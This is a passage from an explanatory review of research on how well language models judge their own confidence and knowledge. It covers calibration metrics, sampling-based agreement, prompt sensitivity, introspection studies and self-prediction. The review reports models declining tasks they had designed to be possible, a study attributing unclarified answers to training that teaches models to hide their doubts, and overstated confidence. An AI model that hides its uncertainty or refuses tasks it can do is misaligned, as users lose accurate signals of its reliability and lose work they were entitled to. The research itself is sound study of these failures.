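$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

The *Brier score* skips the bins. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability $p_i$ and the result $c_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

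$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (p_i - c_i)^2$$

Lower is better for both. If a model's true chance of being right is $c$ and it states a confidence of $s$, its expected Brier score is $c(1-s)^2 + (1-c)s^2$, which is lowest when $s = c$. The model therefore cannot improve its expected score by overstating or understating its confidence.

Suppose two models answer the same ten questions and get the same six right. Model A states 60% confidence every time. Model B states 95% for the six right answers and 85% for the four wrong ones.

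| | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| Model B | 0.37 | 0.29 | 1 |

Model A wins on ECE and the Brier score, although only Model B's confidence could identify the four mistakes.

Real models show the same pattern. In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) trained one 30-billion-parameter model to state its confidence before solving mathematics problems. Its ECE was only 0.023, but its AUROC was 0.508, close to chance. The model solved about 83% of the problems, and its Brier score of 0.143 is almost exactly what it would have got by stating 83% every time. The arithmetic results of Kadavath and colleagues show the reverse. P(IK) trained only on trivia had an AUROC of 0.93 on arithmetic but a Brier score of 0.194. Training on arithmetic as well lowered the Brier score to 0.042. The model trained only on trivia already ranked the sums well,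 and its main problem was the overall level of its confidence.

The Brier score also depends on accuracy. A model that states its average accuracy $a$ as its confidence in every answer scores $a(1-a)$, which is 0.24 at 60% accuracy and 0.09 at 90%. A more accurate model can therefore have a better (lower) Brier score without being any better at identifying which of its answers are wrong.

### What the answer adds

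Finlay and colleagues describe confidence before and after answering as estimates of two different quantities. Before answering, the model estimates the probability of success given the question $x$. Afterwards, it estimates the probability that one particular answer is right, given the question, any written reasoning $z$ and the answer $\hat{y}$:

$$P(\text{correct} \mid x) \qquad \text{and} \qquad P(\text{correct} \mid x, z, \hat{y})$$

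If a model answers a question correctly in six of ten samples, the most accurate confidence it can state before answering is 60%, whichever answer it then gives. After answering, it could in principle assign 100% confidence to each of the six correct answers and 0% to each of the four wrong ones.

A model that states its confidence before answering has to predict the outcome of work it has not done yet, even at temperature 0, where its answer to a question is always the same. Once the answer is in the prompt, the model can check it against the question and use any doubts or mistakes that appear in the reasoning. Seeing the answer should matter more for a long calculation than for a fact that the model either retrieves or doesn't. *Beyond Calibration* tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the results mostly fit this expectation.

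| | AUROC before | AUROC after | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, trivia | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| GPT-5.4, mathematics | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.4, logic puzzles | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, trivia | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, mathematics | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, logic puzzles | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.34 | 0.47 |

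Before solving the mathematics problems, Claude could not predict at all which ones it would get right, but afterwards it could tell its right answers from its wrong ones fairly well. The gains on trivia are within the margin of error but are probably real, because an earlier paper by the same author, *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (Kale, 2026), found gains of 0.04 to 0.08 on factual questions for each of five open models.

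Claude's results on logic puzzles are less clear. Its AUROC fell after answering in both papers. But the earlier paper reports that its ECE improved to 0.27 after answering, while *Beyond Calibration* gives 0.47. Nearly all the other figures for the two commercial models match across the papers, so one of these ECE values may be a mistake.

A model can misjudge an answer even when it has access to that answer. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) gives the example of a question about which type of lens is thicker at the edges than in the middle. The model's P(True) was 0.32 for the wrong answer, "convex", and 0.00 for the right answer, "concave". The probability of the answer's own tokens changed with the wording, from 0.82 for "concave" to 0.59 for "concave lens", although both answers mean the same thing.

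### Agreement among repeated answers

Researchers can also estimate confidence without asking for it, by putting the direct question to the model several times and checking how far the answers agree. *Semantic entropy*, the best-known version, first groups the answers by meaning. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes the usual rule, under which two answers belong together if a second model judges that each implies the other. "NYC" and "New York City" then count as one answer. If a share $q_c$ of the samples falls into group $c$, the semantic entropy is

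$$H = -\sum_c q_c \log_2 q_c$$

According to *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026), five samples with the same meaning have an entropy of 0 bits, and five with different meanings have the maximum of 2.32 bits. If four share a meaning and one differs, the entropy is 0.72 bits.

Semantic entropy fails to detect a mistake that a model repeats in every sample. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) cites an earlier experiment that drew fifteen samples per question. Semantic entropy detected errors with an AUROC of 0.88 when the samples varied, but only 0.46 when they all gave the same wrong answer. The second figure is almost bound to be low, because these errors have the lowest possible entropy, but the number of such errors still matters.

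*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) compared three measures of confidence on trivia questions. The researchers asked DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 for an answer and a confidence in one reply, then asked in a second request for the probability that the answer was true. They also sampled three more answers and counted how many matched the original.

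| AUROC | DeepSeek Flash | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence stated with the answer | 0.956 | 0.937 |
| Probability stated in a second request | 0.920 | 0.959 |
| Agreement with three more answers | 0.765 | 0.790 |

All three extra answers repeated the original mistake for four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Claude's eight. Three extra samples give a crude measure, with only four possible scores, and a study with so few errors cannot establish exact differences. Still, these models' stated confidence was much more informative than agreement among answers, and required fewer requests.

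Althoubi drew eight samples per problem from open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and got much better results from agreement among them. On 500 mathematics problems, agreement had an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.96 for the two Qwen3 models. It was the strongest single signal in the study, ahead of the models' judgments of their own answers. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* had mixed results on 50 hard science questions. Agreement correlated best with correctness, but stated confidence did better at choosing which answers to keep, and all the differences were within the margin of error.

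Agreement among a model's sampled answers seems the better measure of confidence for small open models, because their stated confidence is often stuck near the maximum. For recent commercial models on trivia, the little evidence there is favours asking the model how confident it is. The question sets also differ, and nobody seems to have tested both methods on the strongest models with many samples and many errors.

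Claude Sonnet 5's AUROC of 0.94 is far above the 0.70 that *Beyond Calibration* reports for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on trivia. Part of the gap may come from correct answers being marked as wrong. Meyer and colleagues checked all 26 apparent errors by hand and found that 7 were correct answers. They removed two others because the question was disputed. If a third of the apparent errors in *Beyond Calibration* were also correct, and the model was as confident in them as in its other correct answers, a true AUROC of 0.94 would be measured as about 0.79. That would explain more than half of the gap, and the newer model or the different prompts could explain the rest.

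Multiple-choice questions impose a further limit, because some of the right answers are lucky guesses. Suppose that a model has accuracy $a$ on questions where a random guess is right with probability $g$, and that it either knows the answer or guesses at random. It then knows the answer to a share $K = (a-g)/(1-g)$ of the questions, and Althoubi shows that its AUROC cannot exceed

$$\frac{K}{a} + \frac{(1-K)\,g}{2a}$$

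Google's Gemma-3-12B answered 39% of a set of four-option science questions correctly, so the highest agreement score it could have reached was about 0.74. Its score of 0.61 was poor even against that limit.

### ConfidenceBench and comparisons with people

*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent comparison of commercial models. Its 200 four-option questions are kept private so that they don't end up in training data. They are split equally among spatial puzzles, precise calculations, words from well-known books, and facts that a model could not know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. The model gives its answer and then, in the same reply, the probability that it is correct, so the benchmark measures confidence after answering. Fifteen models each took the test three times, and one human volunteer took it once.

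| | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score for always stating the average accuracy (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 83% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 71% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 77% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69% | 0.096 | 0.145 | 0.214 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

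Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tie on the Brier score. Gemini was right more often, but Claude's stated confidence was a better guide to which of its answers were right. Compared with always stating their own average accuracy, Claude's stated confidence reduced its Brier score by 44%, Gemini's by 28%, and the volunteer's by 50%, the largest reduction in the table. Five of the fifteen models did worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence.

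Some of this success requires only recognising the kind of question. The volunteer got 88% of the calculations right, 92% of the spatial puzzles, 56% of the book questions and 28% of the unknowable ones. (These average 66%, although the paper gives 70.5% overall.) Stating 66% confidence for every question would have produced a Brier score of 0.224, and stating the volunteer's average accuracy for each kind would have reduced it to 0.157. More than half of the volunteer's improvement over a constant 66% could therefore have come from telling the four kinds apart. The same may apply to the models, which tended to state 25% for the unknowable questions.

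One volunteer is weak evidence about people in general, and this one had internet access and a minute per question. Other comparisons have been less favourable to the models. Liu and colleagues cite work by Cash and colleagues among the studies concluding that language models are still far from making effective confidence judgments. *GRACE* (Sung, Fleisig and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark that scores models' calibration against people's, and the leading models of the time struggled on it. People also tend to be overconfident, especially on difficult questions, so they are not a very high standard.

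### Does reasoning first help?

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) compared such models with similar ones that answer directly, and found that the reasoning models' stated confidence was better calibrated in 33 of 36 settings. The advantage held even on factual questions where both kinds of model were about equally accurate, so higher accuracy does not fully explain it. The paper attributes it to reasoning models adjusting their confidence as they work. On ConfidenceBench, GPT-5's Brier score improved from 0.141 with low reasoning effort to 0.117 with the standard setting, but was 0.121 with the high setting.

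Reasoning can also make a model more certain without making it more accurate. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) found this in small models on questions designed to trap them. Fu and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B write solutions to mathematics problems and asked it at successive points whether it could solve the problem. The more of the solution it had written, the closer its probability of "yes" moved to 0 or 1. They also report a rising AUROC, but this measures how well the probability predicted the model's own final "yes" or "no", not whether its solution was correct.

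The effect also depends on the measure of confidence. After reasoning, a model usually gives its final answer token a high probability because the reasoning has already settled on that answer. In the smaller of Althoubi's two Qwen3 models, answers with higher probabilities were more likely to be right when reasoning was off, but more likely to be wrong when it was on. The larger model did not show this reversal. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) found a similar problem in models that answer questions about images. Reasoning worsened the calibration of token probabilities in most settings, but improved the calibration of agreement among answers in all sixteen comparisons.

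Althoubi also found a disadvantage of relying on agreement between answers. Qwen3 lets users switch reasoning on and off without changing the model's parameters. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to be identical with reasoning on. For the smaller model on the 500 mathematics problems, this probability rose from 38% to 51%, and the AUROC of agreement fell from 0.95 to 0.92. Reasoning reduced the number of wrong answers, but the model repeated a larger share of them consistently.

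## When different ways of asking give different verdicts

The paired test puts the direct question and the meta question in separate conversations. In everyday use, it is simpler to ask once and let the model decline. Park and colleagues also tried this by adding a sentence to the direct question that told the model to reply "I don't know" if it lacked the answer. They counted "I don't know" as a "No" to the meta question and any other reply as a "Yes".

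They then computed a strict measure that combines this prompt with the paired test. A question counts only if all three results agree. The model must either answer the direct question correctly, say "Yes" to the meta question and answer when allowed to decline, or answer wrongly, say "No" and decline. If each result were a fair coin flip, all three would agree 25% of the time. Before any special training, the Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters scored 29% to 35%.

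Park and colleagues don't publish how often each model said "I don't know", but we can estimate it roughly by subtracting the accuracy they report under the new prompt from their agreement score, which seems to count correct answers and every "I don't know". From these rates we can also calculate how often all three results would agree if they were independent.

| Model | "No" to the meta question | "I don't know" (estimated) | All three agree | Agreement if unrelated (derived) |
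|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 46% | 14% | 31% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 82% | 24% | 29% | 18% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 64% | 11% | 35% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 65% (derived) | 30% | 47% | 23% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 24% (derived) | 22% | 39% | 30% |

The coin comparison makes the models look slightly worse than they are. The 3-billion-parameter model reached 29%, close to the coins' 25%, but with its mix of replies it would have reached only 18% by chance. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how often the models decline under each wording. When asked about its knowledge, the same model said it did not know the answer to 82% of the questions, but it declined to answer only about a quarter when it had permission to.

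Permission to decline also lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5 14B from 69% to 55%, so the model seems to have declined many questions that it would otherwise have answered correctly. But the accuracy of Qwen1.5 14B rose from 47% to 49%. Declining can't produce a correct answer, so the extra sentence must have changed some of that model's wrong answers to correct ones.

### Extra spaces and shuffled options

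Much smaller changes to a prompt also affect the verdict. *Do We Know What LLMs Don't Know?* (Zhao, Köksal and colleagues, 2025) compared six methods that researchers use to decide whether a model knows an answer.

| Method | The model counts as not knowing if |
|---|---|
| Token probability | the probability of its answer is below a threshold |
| Stated probability | the probability it states for its answer is below a threshold |
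| Hidden states | a classifier trained on its internal activity predicts a wrong answer |
| Self-check | it judges its own answer to be false |
| More information | it says that it needs more information |
| None of the above | it picks this option when the researchers add it |

They applied these methods to six open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, using 1,000 test questions from each of two multiple-choice collections, MMLU and HellaSwag. MMLU covers academic subjects, and HellaSwag asks for the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene. They then repeated the test after inserting extra spaces, misspelling a word, shuffling the answer options, or adding one very easy solved example. None of these changes gives the model new information about the answer, so the researchers argue that a good method should give the same verdict each time.

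According to the paper's abstract, shuffling the options can reduce agreement to around 40%. This figure matches the result for token probability in Mistral-7B on MMLU, and it is the harmonic mean of two overlaps. Of the questions the method accepted as known at least once, it accepted 72% both times, and of those it rejected at least once, it rejected 28% both times. The method gave the same verdict on 75% of all the questions, but most of those were questions it accepted both times. It rejected about 10% of the questions both times and about 25% only once, so a list of what the model doesn't know based on this method would be very different after shuffling.

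Some of these changes may be legitimate, since a model that switches to a different answer can reasonably change its confidence too. Mistral gave the same answer before and after shuffling on only 66% of the questions that the method accepted both times. Extra spaces are a cleaner test because they rarely changed the answer. When Mistral checked its own answers on MMLU, extra spaces left 92% of the answers it accepted both times unchanged but flipped about 20% of all the verdicts.

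The usual scores can hide this. Zhao and colleagues also calculated an F1 score, which combines the share of rejected questions the model really got wrong with the share of its wrong answers the method caught. Mistral's self-check on MMLU scored 0.50 with the original prompts and averaged 0.50 with the spaces, misspellings and shuffled options, even though it rejected a substantially different set of questions after those changes.

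Adding a solved example to the prompt had some of the largest effects. For the method that asks the model whether it needs more information, the example used a question about the chemical symbol for water, which needs no further information, so the reply was "No". Mistral then almost stopped saying that it needed more information, and its F1 score on MMLU fell from 0.24 to 0.02. The researchers suggest that the model was copying the pattern of the example.

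Larger models were not reliably more consistent. In the Llama 3 family, token probability became somewhat more stable with size, but the "none of the above" method was most stable in the 3-billion-parameter model and less stable in the 70-billion-parameter model.

### When two methods judge the same model

Zhao and colleagues also compared the methods with each other, keeping the model, the questions and the prompt the same. Agreement between two methods ranged from 7% to 89% of the questions.

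The 7% agreement comes from Mistral on HellaSwag, where the stated-probability method rejected 99% of the questions and the "none of the above" method rejected 7%. Two methods with these rates can't agree on more than about 7% of the questions, however similarly they rank them. This is why their agreement was far below the 50% that tossing a coin would produce with any method. On MMLU, the same two methods agreed on 54%.

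High agreement can be equally uninformative. The two methods that agreed most often, "none of the above" and "more information", each accepted about 93% of Mistral's answers on HellaSwag, so they would have agreed on about 88% of the questions even if their rejections were unrelated.

The extreme rejection rates come partly from how researchers choose thresholds. For the two probability methods, Zhao and colleagues used a separate set of 1,000 questions to find the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Some of the resulting thresholds were as high as 0.98, which rejected nearly everything, and others as low as 0.01. When the researchers replaced the unreasonable thresholds with 0.5, the overlap score for stated probability after shuffling rose from 0.05 to 0.48 on HellaSwag. The share of identical verdicts stayed at 79%. It was already high because a method that rejects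 almost everything usually gives the same verdict before and after shuffling. Both measures are therefore hard to interpret without the rejection rates.

### Do models keep to their own limits?

Researchers normally choose the questions, which may not match a model's own idea of what it can do. In *Line of Duty*, Kale and Nadadur (2025) instead asked each of five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to invent tasks it could only just do and tasks it could not do. They then gave the model 400 tasks of each kind and let it either complete each one or say why it couldn't.

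The models kept to their own limits on 70% to 80% of the tasks, depending on the model and the prompt. A model that attempted everything would score 50%. (The abstract says that models are unsure of their capabilities "more than 80% of the time", but the results show inconsistency on at least 20% of the tasks.) The score is somewhat harsh because a task counts as inconsistent if the model refuses it both times for different reasons. Any conclusive answer also counts as a sign that the model considers the task possible, even if the answer is wrong.

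The direction of the inconsistency depended on the kind of task. When a task tested the limits of a model's expertise or computing ability, the models usually erred by declaring impossible a task they had designed to be possible. Every reversal by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral Large on these tasks went this way. When a task tested whether a model had the necessary context, most models made the opposite error and completed tasks they had designed to be impossible. Mistral Large, for example, refused only 17% of its own impossible context tasks for the expected reason. Claude was an exception and tended to refuse context tasks it had designed to be possible.

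Some inconsistency is unsurprising because inventing a task is very different from attempting one. A model may mean to leave out a crucial detail but include it anyway, in which case it is right to complete the task. Kale and Nadadur removed malformed tasks by hand, but they deliberately did not impose a human standard of what was possible, so we can't tell from their results how often this happened.

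*Mirage of Mastery* (2025) uses a similar method for science and mathematics. It asks a model to propose a difficult task that is just within its abilities, then changes the task slightly while keeping it coherent. The models' judgments of whether they could do the tasks were inconsistent in more than 45% of cases. The paper attributes this to memorisation, arguing that a model which remembers the solution to one problem wrongly concludes that it can solve similar ones.

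### Recognising ambiguity but answering anyway

Models can also fail to act on a judgment they would make if asked. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten models on 575 ambiguous questions and 425 unambiguous ones from an existing collection. One ambiguous question was "Who played Annie?", which has different answers for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 versions. The models first answered the questions, and in a separate test they judged whether each one was ambiguous.

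GPT-4.1 judged 75.5% of the ambiguous questions to be ambiguous. When asked to answer them, it asked for clarification on 0.3% and never refused. The other models behaved similarly. Claude 3.5 Haiku asked for clarification most often, on 4.9% of the ambiguous questions, but it did so on 5.4% of the unambiguous ones too. Giving the models relevant Wikipedia passages made requests for clarification even rarer.

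The gap between 75.5% and 0.3% overstates how much ambiguity GPT-4.1 recognised, because the model also called 52% of the unambiguous questions ambiguous. Scoring its judgments in the same way as the replies in the paired test gives a d-prime of about 0.65. GPT-4 was similarly good at telling the questions apart, with a d-prime of about 0.53, although it flagged only 15% of the ambiguous questions and 6% of the unambiguous ones. The two models differed mainly in how readily they said "ambiguous".

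Another model, GPT-5 nano, classified GPT-4.1's replies. It labelled 92% of the replies to ambiguous questions as plain answers but found almost no requests for clarification and no refusals, which leaves most of the other 8% unexplained. Even if that whole 8% were requests for clarification, GPT-4.1 would have asked for clarification far less often than it recognised ambiguity.

Su and Cardie blame training that rewards answers people find helpful, which would teach models to hide their doubts. This is plausible, but they did not compare models before and after such training. Their prompt also asked for an answer, and guessing the most likely meaning of "Who played Annie?" may be reasonable. Ambiguity, like the missing weight of the dog, is a flaw in the question rather than a gap in the model's knowledge. The results show that a model may not act on a judgment it is able to make, but they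 don't show that models hide doubts about their own knowledge in the same way.

### Reading probabilities instead of asking

Linguists had already met this problem when they tested what models know about grammar. One method is to compare the probabilities a model gives to possible next words. After "The keys to the cabinet", a model that has learned English grammar should give "are" a higher probability than "is". The other is to ask the model which word is most likely to come next. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) calls the model's reply a metalinguistic judgment, because it is a judgment about language.

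If a model could report its own probabilities perfectly, the two methods would give identical results. But the results need not match, just as a model's "Yes" to a meta question need not reflect the probability of its answer.

Hu and Levy tested six models, from a Flan-T5 with 80 million parameters to OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The models predicted the last word of a sentence, chose the more plausible of two endings, and judged whether sentences were grammatical. For the last task, the researchers compared the probabilities the model assigned to sentences such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied". They also asked the model about the sentences, both one at a time and as a pair, and worded each request in three ways.

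With a few exceptions, reading the models' probabilities worked at least as well as asking them. Models did better when they saw both sentences and chose one than when they judged each on its own. The correlation between the models' preferences under the two methods generally weakened as the task became less like predicting a word, and as the wording moved further from simply presenting the sentence.

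They conclude that a model's failure to give the right judgment when asked doesn't prove that it lacks the knowledge. They compare this to linguists' distinction between competence (what a speaker knows about a language) and performance (what the speaker does on a given occasion). For example, a tired speaker can make a grammatical mistake without having forgotten the rule.

The linguist Roni Katzir had argued that the distinction between competence and performance doesn't apply to language models. He reasoned that a person who misreads a sentence may recover with more time, but a model always computes its probabilities in the same way, so its mistakes reflect its competence. Hu and Levy respond by counting the probabilities of sentences as competence and the replies to prompts as performance. This works well for grammar, where the probabilities themselves can show what the model knows. It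 is less clear that it works for facts, since a model can give a high probability to a false answer. Their experiments also predate most of today's chat models, and they couldn't include the OpenAI chat models available at the time because OpenAI did not provide the necessary probabilities.

### Four explanations for a mismatch

When a model declines a question under one wording and answers it under another, the simplest explanation is that its confidence is the same both times, but the wordings set different thresholds. Park and colleagues' meta question requires certainty for a "Yes", while their single prompt mentions only not knowing. A model with 60% confidence could reasonably say "No" to the first and still answer the second.

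The wording may also raise or lower confidence unpredictably, as extra spaces seem to do. This noise matters most for questions where confidence is already close to the threshold.

The wordings may also lead the model to compute different things. A direct question may make it retrieve an answer, while a meta question may only make it assess how familiar the topic looks. The model would then be confident when asked whether it knows an obscure fact about a famous subject, but much less confident when asked to state that fact.

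Finally, training may have taught the model to answer anything that looks like a request for information, or to sound modest whenever someone asks about its abilities, largely regardless of how confident it is.

A made-up example with ten questions shows how to separate the first explanation from some of the others. The model has a fixed level of confidence in each answer. Under a strict wording, it answers "Yes" only if its confidence is at least 80%, and under a lenient wording, it answers "I don't know" only if its confidence is below 35%.

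| Question | Confidence | Direct answer | Strict wording | Lenient wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | right | Yes | answers |
| 2 | 90% | right | Yes | answers |
| 3 | 85% | right | Yes | answers |
| 4 | 75% | right | No | answers |
| 5 | 70% | right | No | answers |
| 6 | 60% | wrong | No | answers |
| 7 | 55% | right | No | answers |
| 8 | 40% | wrong | No | answers |
| 9 | 30% | wrong | No | I don't know |
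| 10 | 15% | wrong | No | I don't know |

This model has good self-knowledge. Its confidence has an AUROC of 0.96, since only one of the 24 pairs of a right and a wrong answer is in the wrong order. Yet the two wordings disagree on questions 4 to 8, and the three results agree on only half of the questions. A model can therefore have good self-knowledge and still show low agreement under Park and colleagues' strict measure.

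The model declines two questions under the lenient wording, and both are among the seven it declines under the strict wording. This must happen whenever the wordings differ only in their threshold, because any confidence below 35% is also below 80%.

Now suppose that the model had instead declined questions 3 and 10 under the lenient wording and answered question 9. It would have declined question 3 only under the lenient wording and question 9 only under the strict one. No pair of thresholds can produce this result, because the lenient threshold would have to be above the strict one to explain question 3 and below it to explain question 9. When each wording makes the model decline a question that it answers under the other, something other than the threshold must have changed.

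The converse doesn't hold, because one set of refusals can fall inside the other by chance. Qwen2.5 3B said "No" to 82% of the questions, so most of its "I don't know" replies would have been to those questions anyway. None of these studies ran this test, which follows from the definition of a threshold, but some published figures detailed enough to apply it.

### Which explanations fit the data

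Qwen2.5 7B fits the threshold explanation well. It answered correctly and said "Yes" on 24% of the questions in the paired test. All three results agreed on 35%, so on at least 11% it answered wrongly, said "No" and also said "I don't know" when allowed to. Since it apparently said "I don't know" to only about 11% of the questions, nearly all of its "I don't know" replies were to questions where it also said "No". If the two responses were unrelated, only about 64% would have been.

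Qwen1.5 14B is an exception. It declined about 24% of the questions under one wording and 22% under the other. If it had declined all of the 22% under the first wording too, the two wordings would have disagreed on only about 2% of the questions. The model's "Yes" and "No" replies matched its accuracy on 52% of the questions, so all three results would have agreed on at least 49%. They agreed on only 39%, so the wordings must have disagreed on at least 12% of the questions, including at least 5% that the model said it knew and then declined to answer. These estimates use rounded figures, but the gap is too large for rounding to explain.

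Adding "Do you know the answer?" also had opposite effects in two examples hand-picked by Park and colleagues. It made the model deny knowing the answer to the brown coal question, but made it invent an answer to another question on which it had admitted ignorance. Changing only the threshold can't produce both effects, although two such examples don't show how common this is.

Zhao and colleagues' results allow a larger test. When Mistral checked its own answers on HellaSwag, it rejected 44% of them both before and after the researchers inserted extra spaces. Of the questions it rejected at least once, it rejected 63% both times. Out of 1,000 questions, the spaces caused the model to stop rejecting about 100 and start rejecting about 100 others. A different threshold can't be responsible, because the rejection rate hardly changed, and changed answers explain little, because the model rarely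 changed its answer. Noise is the natural explanation, since a stray space gives the model no reason to assess its knowledge differently.

It is harder to show that different ways of asking use different computations, because noise can also produce refusals that cross. Unlike noise, though, different computations should produce a pattern. Kale and Nadadur found one when GPT-4o became more cautious about difficult tasks and less cautious about tasks with missing context. Hu and Levy's correlations, which weaken as the task becomes less like predicting a word, also suggest different computations. If asking only raised or lowered all of a model's preferences by the same amount, the correlation with the original probabilities would be perfect. Noise could weaken it too, but there is no obvious reason why noise should increase as the task becomes less like predicting a word.

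The clearest sign of a habit is that one model almost stopped asking for more information after seeing an example that ended in "No". The near absence of clarifying questions in Su and Cardie's study may be another sign. But a habit that affects every question equally has the same effect as an extreme threshold, so researchers cannot distinguish the two by looking at the pattern of refusals. Either would explain why a model recognises ambiguity when asked and then answers anyway.

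Researchers could test whether the verdicts differ because of noise or because the model computes them differently by asking each kind of question in many wordings and averaging the replies. Averaging would remove most of the noise, so if the averaged answers to "Do you know this?" still picked out different questions than the averaged refusals did, the two would have to rest on different information. Zhao and colleagues came closest to this test. They used three random versions of each small change to the prompt, but compared each version with the original prompt instead of averaging them.

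## Whether self-reports use anything an outsider lacks

A model might say that it knows the name of the brown, fibrous type of coal but not the maiden name of a minor composer's mother. It would probably be right both times, but so would an outsider guessing what the model knows, because the first question looks easy and the second looks obscure. A model could therefore do fairly well on all the tests described so far by judging only how hard each question looks, without using any information about itself.

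Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, say that a model has *privileged access* to a quantity if its internal states encode the quantity and the model can use those states, while an outside observer who sees only the input and output text cannot reliably work the quantity out. They describe a model that seemed able to report its own temperature setting after writing a sentence, but did not meet this definition. It generally reported a high temperature after a request for a "crazy" sentence and a low one after a request for a "factual" sentence, whatever the real setting was. A different model could judge the temperature just as well from the same text.

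### Cues that anyone can read

Two cues to whether a model knows an answer are how hard the question looks and how familiar its names are. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, cite research in which people's apparent insight into their own memories came from shallow cues such as familiarity. How familiar a name is to a language model depends on the model's training texts, so familiarity is partly a fact about that model. But models learn from much the same texts, so a name that is rare for one is usually rare for the others.

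Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, describe some less obvious cues. If a model is good at science and bad at history, the subject of a question predicts whether it will answer correctly. A question with two options is easier to get right by luck than an open one. The answer key may also omit some correct answers. If it gives only "physics" as Daniel Bernoulli's field, for example, an answer naming another of his fields is marked wrong. A classifier can learn which kinds of question have this problem.

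To measure how predictive such cues are, they ran the questions through sBERT, a text-encoding model with only 22.7 million parameters, and trained a classifier on its output to predict which ones Llama-3-8B would answer correctly. sBERT stores few facts and received no information about Llama's internal state, but the classifier's AUROC ranged from 0.67 to 0.83 across six collections of questions. Many published results for predicting a model's errors are not much higher.

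The researchers also trained classifiers on Llama's internal activity. On ParaRel, a collection of factual questions, these scored 0.89, compared with 0.83 for sBERT. On subjects absent from the training questions, the scores fell to 0.70 for Llama's activity and 0.58 for sBERT. On HotpotQA, another collection, they were 0.73 and 0.55 after the researchers removed the two-option questions. Much of the original performance therefore came from the questions, but the classifiers trained on Llama's activity still scored higher after the researchers removed the cues they had found.

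Seo and colleagues treat the remaining difference as a measure of self-awareness. This probably overstates self-awareness, because a tiny text encoder may not detect that a name is obscure, whereas another large model would. A fair comparison needs an outside predictor with about as much knowledge of the world as the model itself.

### Does a model predict itself better than another model can?

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) made this comparison the standard test in *Looking Inward*. They asked models about their own hypothetical answers and did not let them write out any reasoning before replying. For example, a model might have to give the second character of what it would write if asked to complete "Near the summits of Mount". If it would have written "Fuji", the correct reply is "u".

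Models were bad at predicting their own behaviour at first, so the researchers trained them on 30,000 examples of it. They then trained a second model on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour. If only the examples mattered, the second model should have predicted the first about as well as the first predicted itself. The researchers tested both on kinds of task that were not in the training data.

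| Model predicted | Accuracy predicting itself | Accuracy of the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so the result can't be due to one model being better at prediction in general. GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35%, even with more examples.

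In another experiment, Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without giving it any examples of how to predict its new behaviour. When the old and new behaviour differed, GPT-4o predicted the new one 35.4% of the time and the old one 21.7% of the time. A model that had only memorised facts about itself should have favoured the old behaviour.

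They suggest that models do this by *self-simulation*, in which a model internally works out what it would say and then identifies the second character. This would explain why the models failed to predict features of long outputs, such as the name of a story's main character, since a model can't compose a whole story before writing its first word. The advantage also disappeared when models had to predict whether they would give in to a hint or a follow-up such as "Are you sure?" Llama predicted its own behaviour with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 76.5%.

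Self-simulation might also help a model judge what it knows, because the model could work out an answer internally and report how probable that answer is. But the second character of an answer depends only on the model, while the correctness of the answer also depends on the world. A model could predict perfectly that it will say "isolationism" without knowing that this is wrong. The experiments therefore show that models have privileged access to some simple facts about their own behaviour, but do not show that they have such access to whether their answers are correct.

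### The same test without extra training

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, question whether the self-versus-other comparison is fair. Two models trained on different data may predict each other poorly simply because they are different. A model is always more similar to itself than to any other model, so it should have some advantage in predicting itself even without privileged access.

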